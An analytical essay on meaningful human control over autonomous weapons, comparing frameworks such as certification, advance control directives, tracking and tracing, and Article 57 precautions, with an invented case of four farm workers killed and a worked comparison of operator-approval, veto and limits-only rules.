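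One of Cummings's own cases shows a limit of certification. In May 1999 an American aircraft dropped a JDAM on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process had missed the error. The bomb worked, so no test of the weapon would have prevented the strike. Cummings replies that the line of accountability in such cases is clear, but that doesn't prevent the mistake. The case also gives little support to the single-operator model, since a pilot flying to given coordinates had little chance of spotting an error in the map.

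A weapon could beat human crews on average and still do much worse than them in snow or among farm vehicles. A certificate is therefore useful to a commander only if it lists the conditions it covers.

### Control as prior command

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt, the philosopher and cognitive scientist who wrote with Copeland on Australia's system, identifies three situations in which supervision breaks down. A swarm has too many members for one person to follow. Countermeasures against a missile or a cyberattack act too quickly for a person to follow. An underwater vehicle crossing an ocean at a few knots does so little that nobody can stay attentive.

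Her solution is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, which records what patients want doctors to do once they can no longer decide for themselves. An "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do in situations where no human could judge properly at the time. People with the authority to command would write it without time pressure and with experts available, after working with the system in development, exercises and trials. Simulations would slow down a fast system until people could follow each decision, or speed up a slow one until they could understand its behaviour. For a swarm, engineers could run many simulations and show commanders how widely the results varied. The group could refuse to authorise an action, and after an incident lawyers could compare what the system did with the directive.

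Devitt offers a method but does not say which legal requirements or operational limits a directive should contain. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to be bound by one. The comparison with medical directives seems weakest on two important points. A patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, whereas a control directive determines what happens to other people. A doctor can also interpret the patient's directive when the illness takes an unexpected turn, while a weapon has to apply its directive alone. The method therefore suits situations that its drafters can describe fully, such as an incoming missile, far better than an open-ended search.

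Hepworth and colleagues use "command" differently, building on mission command, a tradition that goes back to the Prussian army. In mission command, commanders state the purpose, the general method and the desired result, and leave subordinates to work out the rest. Commanders also assign roles, set constraints and monitor progress. Hepworth and colleagues would delegate authority to act within the commander's intent, rather than list authorised actions as Devitt's directive would. This gives the machine more freedom when the unexpected happens, but makes it harder for an investigator to tell whether the machine stayed within its authority.

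Hepworth and colleagues' own comparison of Western doctrines shows the main weakness. They tabulate the principles of mission command and mark whether a machine can satisfy each one. They answer yes for competence and risk acceptance, and "Yes and No", depending on the context, for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. They answer no for mutual trust, which nearly all the doctrines list. A commander can trust a good lieutenant to notice when an order has stopped making sense. The guardrails they want in design, testing, deployment and use would have to replace that trust.

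### How the stages depend on one another

Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) arranges the common elements of earlier proposals in order of dependence. The first is awareness, meaning that the operator and the commander understand both the weapon and the target area. Awareness informs their choice of weapon and the limits they place on its surroundings. Awareness and those limits together allow them to predict what the weapon will do. Accountability comes last, because it is difficult to blame people for results they could not have foreseen.

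According to Kwik, awareness fails when people do not understand the system, trust it too much, or do not know enough about where it is operating. Any of these failures undermines every later stage of control. For example, a commander might set a one-hour limit without knowing that the weapon confuses tractors with armoured vehicles. The limit reduces the number of mistakes, but it would prevent an attack on a tractor only by luck.

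The philosopher Steven Umbrello combines two accounts of control in *Coupling Levels of Abstraction in Understanding Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* (2021). At the operational level he follows Ekelhof's account, in which planning and command constrain what the weapon does. At the design level he borrows two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its surroundings. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for it. Umbrello argues that even full autonomy is no longer a problem if a weapon meets the demands of both levels.

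A developer may understand a weapon's software and a commander its mission, while nobody understands how the two will interact. The weapon then fails the tracing test, no matter how many people have signed for it.

### Control points and how they fail

Combined, the frameworks give nine points at which people could exercise control. The table lists the records that each step would ordinarily leave.

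| Control point | Responsible role | Record left behind | Typical way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to acquire | Government and defence ministry | Strategy papers, purchase requirement | A vague requirement leaves developers to decide what the weapon is for |
| Data, architecture and interface | Developers | Data descriptions, design files, version history | The data are unrepresentative, or the screen hides uncertainty |
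| Testing | Test engineers and military evaluators | Test plan and results | Tests leave out conditions that the weapon later meets |
| Legal review | Weapons lawyers | Written opinion, with any conditions on use | The opinion concerns an older version of the software |
| Training and certification | Instructors and unit commanders | Qualification records | Crews learn the controls but not the weapon's limits |
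| Mission limits | Commander, with legal and intelligence staff | Orders, rules of engagement, any advance directive | The area changes after approval |
| Activation | Person who launches the weapon | Time, place and settings | That person trusts the folder without checking it |
| Supervision | Operator | System log, radio and video recordings | Automation bias, boredom, excessive speed or a jammed link |
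| Evaluation afterwards | Investigators and headquarters staff | Report on effects and causes | The findings never reach the developers |

Most of these records show that somebody completed a step, but they are much weaker evidence of what that person understood, which matters to both Kwik and Umbrello. An investigator could find nine signatures and still not know whether anyone had realized that the weapon's trouble with tractors was relevant to the farms in the valley.

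### What has been tried

Armed forces have long used most of the controls that these frameworks describe. The Canberra Working Group, an international group of scholars and practitioners who met in 2019, noted that several states already use the same control procedures for crewed and remotely piloted aircraft. In E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*, the group expects the essential checks to need only small changes for autonomous versions. Sanders likewise calls Australia's system a reframing of existing processes. But most of that experience comes from weapons whose targets people choose, and it applies only partly to weapons that search for their own targets.

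In February 2026, the US Air Force publicly validated its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a common template for designing autonomy software, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026). The SIPRI and ICRC limits have influenced UN drafting, and armed forces already apply some of them individually.

The other frameworks are mainly proposals. The certificates Cummings proposed depend on international standards that did not exist at the time. Devitt leaves others to work out the legal form of an advance directive, and Hepworth and colleagues illustrate meaningful human command with a fictional operation. Trabucco, Kwik and Umbrello offer ways of analysing control, which an armed force could use without changing much. Nobody appears to have tested whether forces that follow one of these frameworks mistakenly strike fewer civilians than forces that don't.

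### What the frameworks demand in practice

These frameworks all need specialists who are scarce. A legal reviewer has to understand test statistics, and an engineer has to explain to a commander, in usable terms, when the weapon is likely to go wrong. Trabucco recommends that states recruit lawyers and engineers and train them together. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* proposes a similar layered process for AI decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets but do not fire. The same few specialists would presumably have to review those systems as well.

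Testing takes more capacity than the frameworks tend to allow for. If an armed force wants 95 per cent confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in a hundred, it needs 299 independent trials without a mistake, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. For fewer than one in a thousand, it needs 2,995. A single mistake raises the 299 to 473. The result also holds only for conditions like those of the test, so dusk, snow and camouflage each need separate trials. To show that the weapon is better than humans, as Cummings requires, testers must put human crews through the same conditions.

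Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero unless engineers can show that the change could not have affected how the weapon recognises targets. An armed force that wants to fix a fault quickly has a strong incentive to call the change minor, and Trabucco's phrase "substantially altered" has no defined threshold. Someone other than the unit that wants the update should probably set one.

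Weapons that keep learning after deployment are harder still to control. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that such learning makes legal reviews before deployment meaningless. This is a strong objection to weapons that change themselves in the field, but a much weaker one if engineers freeze the software and release new versions only after testing. The UN draft would also bar a system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention.

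A commander may never learn of a fault that everybody at the factory knows about. If testers find that a weapon mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, the finding has to pass from the test report into the legal opinion, then into the rules of engagement and the orders for a particular mission. Sanders stresses that each later stage needs a way to enforce the limits set earlier. Engineers could build some of these limits into the software, so that the weapon does not activate over farmland. But a map can be out of date, and McFarland notes in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that automated systems tend to fail in conditions their control software was not explicitly developed to handle. The commander therefore still needs to know why the limit is there.

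In a coalition, the stages may take place in different countries. One partner may build the weapon, another may develop the target and a third may launch. Devitt and Copeland expect AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, to lead to more sharing of AI and more closely aligned rules. But Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds Australia and Britain, while the United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy. Trabucco raises the question of states with contrasting approaches and leaves it open. An Australian reviewer may need test data that the United States has classified. The partners could agree to always apply the strictest member's limits. But if that member requires an operator to approve each attack, the others can no longer use the weapon autonomously, and their plan may depend on doing so.

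## Moral and legal arguments about shared control

Before a coalition launches an autonomous weapon, dozens of people in several countries may influence what it will strike. But influence alone does not amount to control, since the mechanic who fuels the aircraft also influences the strike, and nobody would say that the mechanic controls it. Defenders of distributed control therefore need to explain when many people jointly control a weapon and when they do not.

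Umbrello borrowed the conditions of tracking and tracing from an influential account of this kind, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The paper starts from a theory of everyday moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that you control what you do if the process behind your decision responds to reasons and is really your own. A phobia can prevent the process from responding to reasons. An agoraphobic, for example, may see every reason to help someone in the street and still be unable to go out. If you have been brainwashed, the process is not really your own. Tracking and tracing extend these two requirements from one mind to a system of people, software and machines.

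### Tracking

The test for whether a weapon responds to human reasons and to the facts, which the authors adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, concerns what would happen if things were different. Let P be "there are children at the target", and let M be whatever method the attacker uses to find out. M tracks P if both of these hold:

- if P were true, M would report P;
- if P were false, M would not report P.

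A good record is not enough to show that a weapon is under human control. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The test for control is therefore whether the weapon would behave differently if the commander's reason for attacking disappeared.

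Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as well as those of the operator, which supports the case for distributed control. A legislature's ban, a lawyer's condition and a commander's boundary can all shape what a weapon does when none of these people is present. People can also simplify the surroundings instead of improving the machine. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may still be under control on a road closed to them, and a commander who sends a weapon only into empty desert does much the same.

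Circumstances can change between planning and attack. Suppose that enemy forces leave a valley an hour after launch and farmers return. The planners no longer have a reason to attack, and would call the weapon off if they knew. The weapon tracks their reasons only if it can detect the change itself, or if somebody who is still watching can get a message to it. Adding more planners does not make the weapon more responsive if none of them is still watching. An armed force could test responsiveness fairly directly by changing one important fact after launch in an exercise and seeing whether the strike still goes ahead.

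Tracking also does not ensure that a weapon is used lawfully. If a commander deliberately uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack, it may follow her reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since they treat control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. They also leave open whose reasons should prevail when several people's reasons conflict, which is bound to happen when control is spread over a weapon's whole life cycle.

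### Tracing

We blame a drunk driver for a crash, even if the driver was in no state to control the car at the time, because we can trace the crash back to an earlier, sober decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to cases involving several people. For example, an airline pilot normally defers to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. But the pilot had an earlier duty to check that the system would allow safe flying, or to have others check it, and the system's designers had a duty to make such checks possible. If the pilot did everything right and the engineers misunderstood their own system, responsibility traces back to the engineers.

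A weapon passes only if at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand what it can do and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for its effects.

Meaningful human control requires the same person to understand a weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Distributing control can undermine this by splitting the two between people. In one example, the programmers know the machine's limits very well but assume that the commanders will answer for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the machine because they have had too little training with it. Nobody intends any misuse, but the weapon is outside meaningful human control because neither group has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

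The authors take a position between Roorda and the philosopher Peter Asaro, who insists that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. They agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that a commander who follows today's procedures will understand enough. They borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what an already busy general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. It includes whether the enemy could tamper with the software, how much supervision the mission needs, whether the staff could deactivate the weapon at once and how well its operators are trained.

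So tracing requires one person, but that person need not be present during the attack. This is less than the single-operator model requires but more than most life-cycle frameworks do, since an armed force could complete all nine of Australia's stages without anyone meeting both conditions. The phrase "in a position to understand" is a weakness, because a commander who sat through a briefing without following it might qualify. To exclude that commander, someone has to check what he or she understood from the briefing.

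A roughly similar legal argument appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), according to which nobody can lawfully use a weapon whose design prevents the user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, because this amounts to firing blind. A later ICRC position paper (2026) applies this argument particularly to weapons whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation. Adding more planners does not solve the problem if none of them knows what the weapon will do.

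### What needs someone there at the time

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control has three functions, and that people must fulfil all of them in every use of a weapon. People act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, provide a basis for accountability so that a court can hold someone responsible for a crime, and exercise moral agency so that no machine decides who dies.

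The case for a human fail-safe rests on the kind of mistakes machines make. Researchers have caused image-recognition systems to classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. A weapon may perform well on average and still make errors like these, which any soldier would have caught. Several people can share much of the work of catching them, and can do it before an attack. Testers can discover that the system mistakes turtles for rifles, and a commander can keep the weapon away from roads that school buses use.

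But some errors cannot show up until the weapon is in the air. The Israeli Harpy NG, Amoroso and Tamburrini's example, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. In that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. Planners can reduce this risk in advance only by shortening the mission or cancelling it. Otherwise the fail-safe has to be a person who is watching, with time to act and a working link to the weapon. Even then, the person may be of little use if events move too fast or if they trust the machine too much. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that this excessive trust gets worse when the person's only task is to override a choice the machine has already made.

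Accountability requires a person whose knowledge and intentions connect them closely enough to the result. It does not similarly require that person to be present, since a court can convict someone who planned a crime weeks ahead. Whether a long chain of people includes such a person is a separate problem.

Moral agency is the most contested of the three. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even in war we have to acknowledge the people we kill as persons, and that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody has decided whether its target should live or die. Susanne Burri replies that a lethal robot following its algorithms is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this reduces a decision about killing to a check that the target is legitimate. Another problem with the analogy is that someone sends the weapon and nobody sends the lion, so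 it seems more natural to ask whether the sender showed the victims proper respect. This framing somewhat supports the case for distributed control, because the sender could be a planner.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's treatment of missiles supports the same conclusion. They count each hit as a person's decision if that person identifies a particular line of enemy tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves. They don't say the same of the British Brimstone missile in the mode where it searches for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by an operator, because the operator never picked out the tanks. (The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a human could select targets by laser, since the autonomous version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.) But they slightly soften their ban on level 5 by allowing that "boxed" autonomy might be enough if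 the limits on space and time were so strict that the targeting decisions remained traceable to people.

Moral agency seems to require that a human choose the particular targets, which people can do beforehand. The staff chose the compound as the F-16's target, but nobody chooses the particular targets of a weapon that searches a valley, unless the valley is very small.

Distributed control cannot leave mercy to planners, because they cannot accept a surrender that has not happened yet. The ICRC notes that a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. To a sensor, someone laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like someone about to shoulder it. A pilot above the clouds cannot accept a surrender either, so the argument is strongest where the machine replaces a soldier close enough to see one.

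### Roff's objection

Tracing and moral agency both leave room for decisions that people make well before the attack, so distributed control may not be an alternative to meaningful human control. Roff, who helped develop the concept of meaningful human control, thinks much of the argument rests on a misunderstanding, because the term always referred to processes and rules. In her retrospective essay for CERL, *Magnifying human confusion*, she points out that nobody has ever had complete physical control over any weapon. People cannot control a stone after it leaves the sling, and the same is true of arrows shot from longbows and of nuclear missiles. She adds that preferring weapons with a human at the trigger can lead to perverse results if it means choosing an unguided mortar over something more accurate.

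Roff prefers to ask who has the authority to use force and what they may delegate. She points to American doctrine, which distinguishes positive control, the assurance that forces will carry out authorised instructions, from negative control, the prevention of unauthorised use. Organisations provide both through rules and chains of command, so it would make little sense to expect a single operator to provide either.

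The history largely supports Roff, and anyone who presents distributed control as the opposite of meaningful human control is partly attacking a straw man. Serious defenders of the single-operator model don't ask for physical control either. They want somebody to have the authority, information and time to approve or stop an attack while it is under way. The real disagreement is about whether the last human judgement may come before the weapon has found its target. Roff's CERL essay is much less firm on this question of timing. She writes that just war theory contains no moral requirement of physical proximity, but that temporal proximity "may be arguable". In her own paper with Moyes, she wanted a human order between one attack and the next.

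### Divided killing and moral restraint

Roff trusts processes and rules to restrain violence. Two other scholars fear that they can do the opposite. Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage or fear, which machines do not feel. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, answer that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. They rely on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence:

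- **Authorization:** an authority's approval takes the place of one's own judgement.
- **Routinization:** the work becomes a series of small procedural steps, so there are few occasions on which a moral question comes up.
- **Dehumanization:** victims become members of a category, and the people who process them lose some of their own sense of agency.

Renic and Schwarz trace these processes through several cases. In Vietnam, American officials measured progress by counting enemy dead, and almost anyone in a conical hat or loose "black pajamas" became a potential enemy. The US drone programme first targeted confirmed, high-level terrorists, but its standards slipped as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". Renic and Schwarz deny any moral equivalence between autonomous weapons and the genocides they also discuss, but claim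 that the processes are similar and that autonomous weapons intensify them.

Routinization is the most relevant of the three to distributed control. If different offices design the weapon, program it and set its parameters, each can do its job well by its own standards without anyone having to consider whether the people targeted should die. Adding layers of control may therefore reduce restraint, although the frameworks are meant to increase it.

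This is a serious worry, but the history does not show that a human operator would resolve it. Soldiers in Vietnam pulled their own triggers, and the American drones had human pilots. Renic and Schwarz concede that systems with more human involvement fall short all the time, but they object that autonomous weapons lack even the capacity to do better. That is true of the weapon, but less obviously true of the organisation around it, where a lawyer can refuse a target and a tester can hold back a release. They also accept that some systematic rules, including the law of war, protect people. Their argument is strongest against a division of labour so fine that nobody sees the whole attack. Historical analogies cannot measure how much less responsible people in such a chain feel, but experiments can.

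### The problem of many hands

Even people who feel fully responsible may be hard to blame. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Amoroso and Tamburrini show how it would arise in court. After an unlawful strike, the commander says the weapon made a bizarre error that no commander could have foreseen. The programmers say they had a limited role in a very complex system, and the reviewers say nobody could test the weapon against every possible battlefield. These defences may all be true. GIGA adds that humanitarian law places responsibility on the commander who authorised the deployment, although holding one commander responsible cannot account for the part played by so many others.

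One good reply is that a person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. If two people push a car off a cliff, each of them is fully to blame. Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the ICRC, takes this view of targeting in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writing that the chain of decisions involves as many levels of liability as it has links. The intelligence service answers for unreliable information. The planners, who cannot inspect every target themselves, answer if they receive reliable information and decide badly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. This view works well when at least one participant in the chain is at fault, but it offers little help in assigning responsibility when everyone did their part adequately.

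Burri puts the burden on whoever deploys the weapon. A conscientious commander will use it only where it can recognise conditions that are sufficient to make killing permissible, and one who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the result. The simplicity of this rule is a great merit, but Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that it assumes a great deal of knowledge. They use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. To rely on this, commanders must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they expect. They can be confident of that over open sea, but not in a city where several armed groups and their machines are reacting to one another, and a court may well accept this uncertainty as an excuse.

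The remaining reply, based on tracing, is that people have a duty to ask about a weapon before they use it. A commander who could not have understood the weapon during the attack may still be at fault for launching it without finding out more. This seems to me the most promising reply because it treats ignorance as a possible failing rather than an excuse, though it still depends on somebody having had a reason to ask.

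The single-operator model has the same problem, because an operator who approves a strike relies on the same developers and analysts as everyone else. Holding the operator responsible for something that nobody in that position could have known would give the public someone to blame, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that such attributions of responsibility are unfair and hard to enforce in court.

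### What Article 57 requires, and until when

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the principal legal text on precautions, imposes several duties on different people at different times, so it fits neither model neatly.

| Provision | Duty | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians | Everyone conducting military operations | Throughout, including troop movements before any attack |
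| 57(2)(a) | Verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | Before the attack |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or is specially protected, or that civilian harm would be excessive | The text names nobody | For as long as anyone can still change the outcome |
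| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | The text names nobody | Before the attack |

The duties in 57(2)(a) suit distributed control because they are plural and concern the work of headquarters staff. By contrast, Quéguiner reads the duty to cancel as binding at every level, and above all as a personal duty of whoever learns something during the operation that the planners did not know. If aircrew sent to bomb a command centre see a red cross on the roof, they must suspend the attack and ask for confirmation. A tank driver ordered to destroy a bridge who notices fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it must not assume that the planners allowed for them.

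The duty to cancel an attack can continue after a weapon is launched. In April 1999, a NATO pilot who had already fired at a Yugoslav radar noticed a church close by and steered the weapon into some woods, where it exploded harmlessly. Headquarters can also cancel an attack. In the same month, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy they had been attacking was military. They sent a slower aircraft to look, suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, and called it off when they heard that the convoy included civilian vehicles. Quéguiner notes that this does not excuse them if they should have had doubts before the first strikes. The pilot's decision fits the single-operator model, but the convoy attack was stopped by an organisation, though one that could still see its target and contact its aircraft.

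The law does not quite require that somebody always be able to cancel an attack. The duty to cancel applies "if it becomes apparent" that something is wrong, and an ordinary artillery shell is lawful even though nobody can recall it. But an armed force can hardly satisfy the duty by making sure that nobody can notice a problem. Discussing the rule on choosing means of attack, Quéguiner argues that states need not buy the most precise weapons available, but must use them if they have them and it is practically possible. By the same reasoning, a force whose weapon has a working abort link would need a good reason to attack without it. Enemy jamming could be a good reason, but saving on staff probably would not be.

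If a weapon searches for its targets, the harder issue is when planners can finish checking them. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. Users must therefore complete all the legal assessments before activation, and these must cover every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and time it is active. Users must also allow for any change they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits. Targets should be things whose legal status is unlikely to change before the strike, which in practice means objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

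Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disagrees about the timing. Sari divides target verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and establishing which particular object the attack will hit. Planners may be certain that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether an object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. Since the duty to verify concerns the actual object, nobody can fully discharge it when activating the weapon. Nor can they fully discharge the duty to avoid excessive civilian harm at that point, because weighing the harm from a strike on a military target requires first knowing that the target is military.

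Sari also reads the words "those who plan or decide" as calling for assessments before the attack is carried out, rather than by individual fighters at the moment of engagement, so the argument does not necessarily support the single-operator model. The analysis divides the parts of verification between people and machines. Some verification remains after launch, and either a human must handle it or the weapon must perform it well enough for the law to accept.

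Both readings create difficulties for the replacement version of distributed control. Neither would let planners approve a category of target and a valley full of farms and do nothing further. The ICRC's reading allows planners to do all the legal work, but only within limits that would exclude most of what armed forces might want a searching weapon for. Sari's allows a less predictable mission but leaves some of that work to be done during the attack. I find Sari's reading closer to the wording, "the objectives to be attacked", but the ICRC's rule is easier for a commander to apply.

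### Three reasonable mistakes

A case shows what happens when something goes wrong and nobody behaved badly. The valley, the numbers and the people are invented.

A developer tests a weapon that hunts mobile rocket launchers. In 500 trials at dusk, it twice mistakes a tractor with a trailer for a launcher. This error rate of 0.4 per cent is within the 1 per cent the contract allows, so the developer records the result in an annex and delivers the weapon. A commander wants to use it in a farming valley. Surveillance on three evenings shows that everyone leaves the fields by six, and according to the test summary, the weapon met its requirement. The commander allows it to search from seven until eight. That evening, with rain on the way, four farm workers stay late to finish the harvest. An operator sees a blurred outline for eight seconds with a match score of 94 per cent. The instructions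 are to abort below 90 per cent, so the operator lets the attack continue, and it kills all four workers.

International criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge, though some offences require less. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for example, interpreted "wilfully" attacking civilians to include recklessness but not negligence. Here everybody believed that the weapon would hit a launcher. Sari cites the same tribunal's appeal judgment in the Karadžić case, where the test was whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. The commander and the operator would probably pass that test. The developer is even further from intending to kill civilians, so most likely nobody has committed a crime.

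The doctrine of **command responsibility** makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It requires a crime by a subordinate, but the operator committed no crime and a weapon cannot commit one. The doctrine therefore doesn't make a commander responsible for what a machine does, although people sometimes suggest it as the natural way to do so. The commander can still be guilty of a crime in launching the attack, but only with the required state of mind.

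**State responsibility.** A state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and owes compensation if their acts breach the Protocol. This requires showing a breach, but not proving that any individual had a guilty mind. Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and Quéguiner stresses that the duty to verify targets does not require getting the right result. If the state took every feasible precaution, the deaths are a lawful accident and the state owes nothing.

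The families can still argue that the state failed to take feasible precautions. It was feasible to put the tractor result in the commander's summary, or to ask about the harvest. The state tested and accepted the weapon, gathered the surveillance and trained the operator, so its people may between them have had everything they needed to prevent the strike. A tribunal that looked at the state's conduct as a whole could find that it failed to take these precautions, even though no individual acted unreasonably. This is the best claim in the case, but it is far from certain to succeed, and it is weaker if the annex never left a private company, because a contractor's employees are not members of the armed forces.

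| Form of responsibility | What the families would have to show | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's crime | Intent, or knowing help with someone else's crime | Not liable |
| The commander's own crime | Intent or knowledge, or recklessness for some offences | Not liable |
| The operator's crime | The same | Not liable |
| Command responsibility | A crime by subordinates | Not available |
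| State responsibility | A breach, such as failing to pass on a known weakness | Arguable |

If one person had made a single reasonable mistake, nobody would be criminally liable either, and the same is true of crewed aircraft today, so this result can't be blamed on distribution alone. But distribution does affect how much each person knows. If one officer had known that the weapon confuses tractors with launchers at dusk, that rain was coming at harvest time, and that a match score of 94 per cent was not enough to tell the two apart, launching anyway would have looked reckless and been close to a crime. Because that knowledge was divided among three people, each of them made only an excusable error.

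Small changes to the facts would restore individual liability. A developer who deleted the two failures from the report would face serious liability, at least under national law. So would a commander who read the annex and ignored it. If the operator saw people climb onto the trailer and had time to abort, the duty to cancel would apply, and letting the attack continue could be a crime.

### What would close the gap

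The simplest remedy is for states to agree to pay for all civilian harm from autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove fault. The families of the four workers would get compensation, and the state would have a reason to fix the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not object to compensation, but they deny that it can replace criminal law, because state responsibility mainly repairs damage, while a conviction condemns the act and punishes the person. They quote the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". That is true, but if everyone did act reasonably, it is hard to see whom a court should punish, and payment may be all that the families are owed.

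If the operator had been required to approve each attack, they would very likely have approved this one, given the same eight seconds and the same score, and that decision would have been just as reasonable. The requirement would make it clear whom to question, though there would still be no one to convict. Requiring approval would save lives only if the operator also got a better picture, more time, or a warning about tractors.

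A more promising change is to require a named officer to compare the weapon's known weaknesses with the area, season and hour of each mission before it begins. The developer would have a duty to disclose those weaknesses, and the officer would have the power to refuse the mission. This comes close to meeting the tracing condition, since one person would both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for using it. An officer who skipped the comparison would also find it harder to plead ignorance. States could make skipping it a disciplinary offence under national military law without waiting for a treaty. They have agreed at the UN that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but they have not yet agreed which humans.

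The officer would have caught the tractor problem if the annex had been clear and someone had recorded the harvest dates. But an officer who finishes the comparison at half past six and approves the mission because the fields are empty will not know that four people return to work at seven.

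## One mission compared under three control rules

An operator watching the valley at seven o'clock might have noticed the four workers coming back, but might well have missed them with thirty other objects to look at. Whether a live operator or a good set of limits protects civilians better depends heavily on quantities like the number of objects each operator has to watch, and simple arithmetic can show which ones matter most. The mission below is a larger version of the one in the farming valley, and all its figures are illustrative.

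An armed force sends fifteen loitering munitions to search 25 km² for mobile rocket launchers over two hours. Software compares each munition's camera images with a target profile, and any object that matches is a candidate. For most of the mission there is little to find. Then an enemy rocket unit starts to move, and within ten minutes the munitions find 30 candidates, two each.

The commander could run the mission under any of three rules:

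- **Approval:** an operator must approve each attack.
- **Veto:** the munitions attack by themselves while an operator watches and can stop them.
- **Limits only:** planners, lawyers and the commander fix the area, hours and target type beforehand, and nobody approves the individual attacks.

The three rules correspond to levels 3, 4 and 5 on the scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted from Sharkey. A sensible force would set limits under all three, so the comparison is about how much an operator adds to those limits.

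### Thirty candidates in ten minutes

Suppose a careful review takes 40 seconds, enough to study the picture and look for civilians nearby. Thirty reviews would take 20 minutes, but the operator has only ten, so 15 candidates get reviewed. Research on drone control measures this kind of limit with "fan-out", which *FleetScape* (2026) explains as an estimate of how many drones one person can control, based on the drones' activity time and the time each needs with the operator. Here each munition produces a candidate every five minutes and each review takes 40 seconds, so one operator can handle about seven of the 15 munitions.

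Under the approval rule, the munitions leave the other 15 candidates alone, and some launchers escape. The commander can accept that or add operators. Two would be just enough if a candidate appeared every 20 seconds, but vehicles in a moving unit tend to appear in bunches, so three is more realistic. The commander could also tell a single operator to spend only 20 seconds on each candidate, but the operator would then be more likely to make errors. *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search* (2023) models an operator looking for underwater mines in videos that arrive at random and queue, and finds that a heavy workload makes errors more likely. Finally, the commander could approve the whole column at once, but that approval would also cover a tractor stuck in the column.

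Under the veto rule, the munitions attack all 15 unreviewed candidates instead of leaving them alone. A 40-second pause before each attack doesn't help much, because it runs out while the candidate is still waiting in the queue. If the munition instead waits until the operator has looked, the veto rule becomes, in effect, an approval rule. The commander can still make the veto effective by flying seven munitions instead of 15, or by capping attacks at the operator's pace of three every two minutes.

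Under limits only, there is no queue, and the commander can deal with the 30 candidates only before launch. A narrower target profile, fewer munitions or a cap on the number of attacks would each reduce the possible damage, but would not identify the one wrong candidate among the 30.

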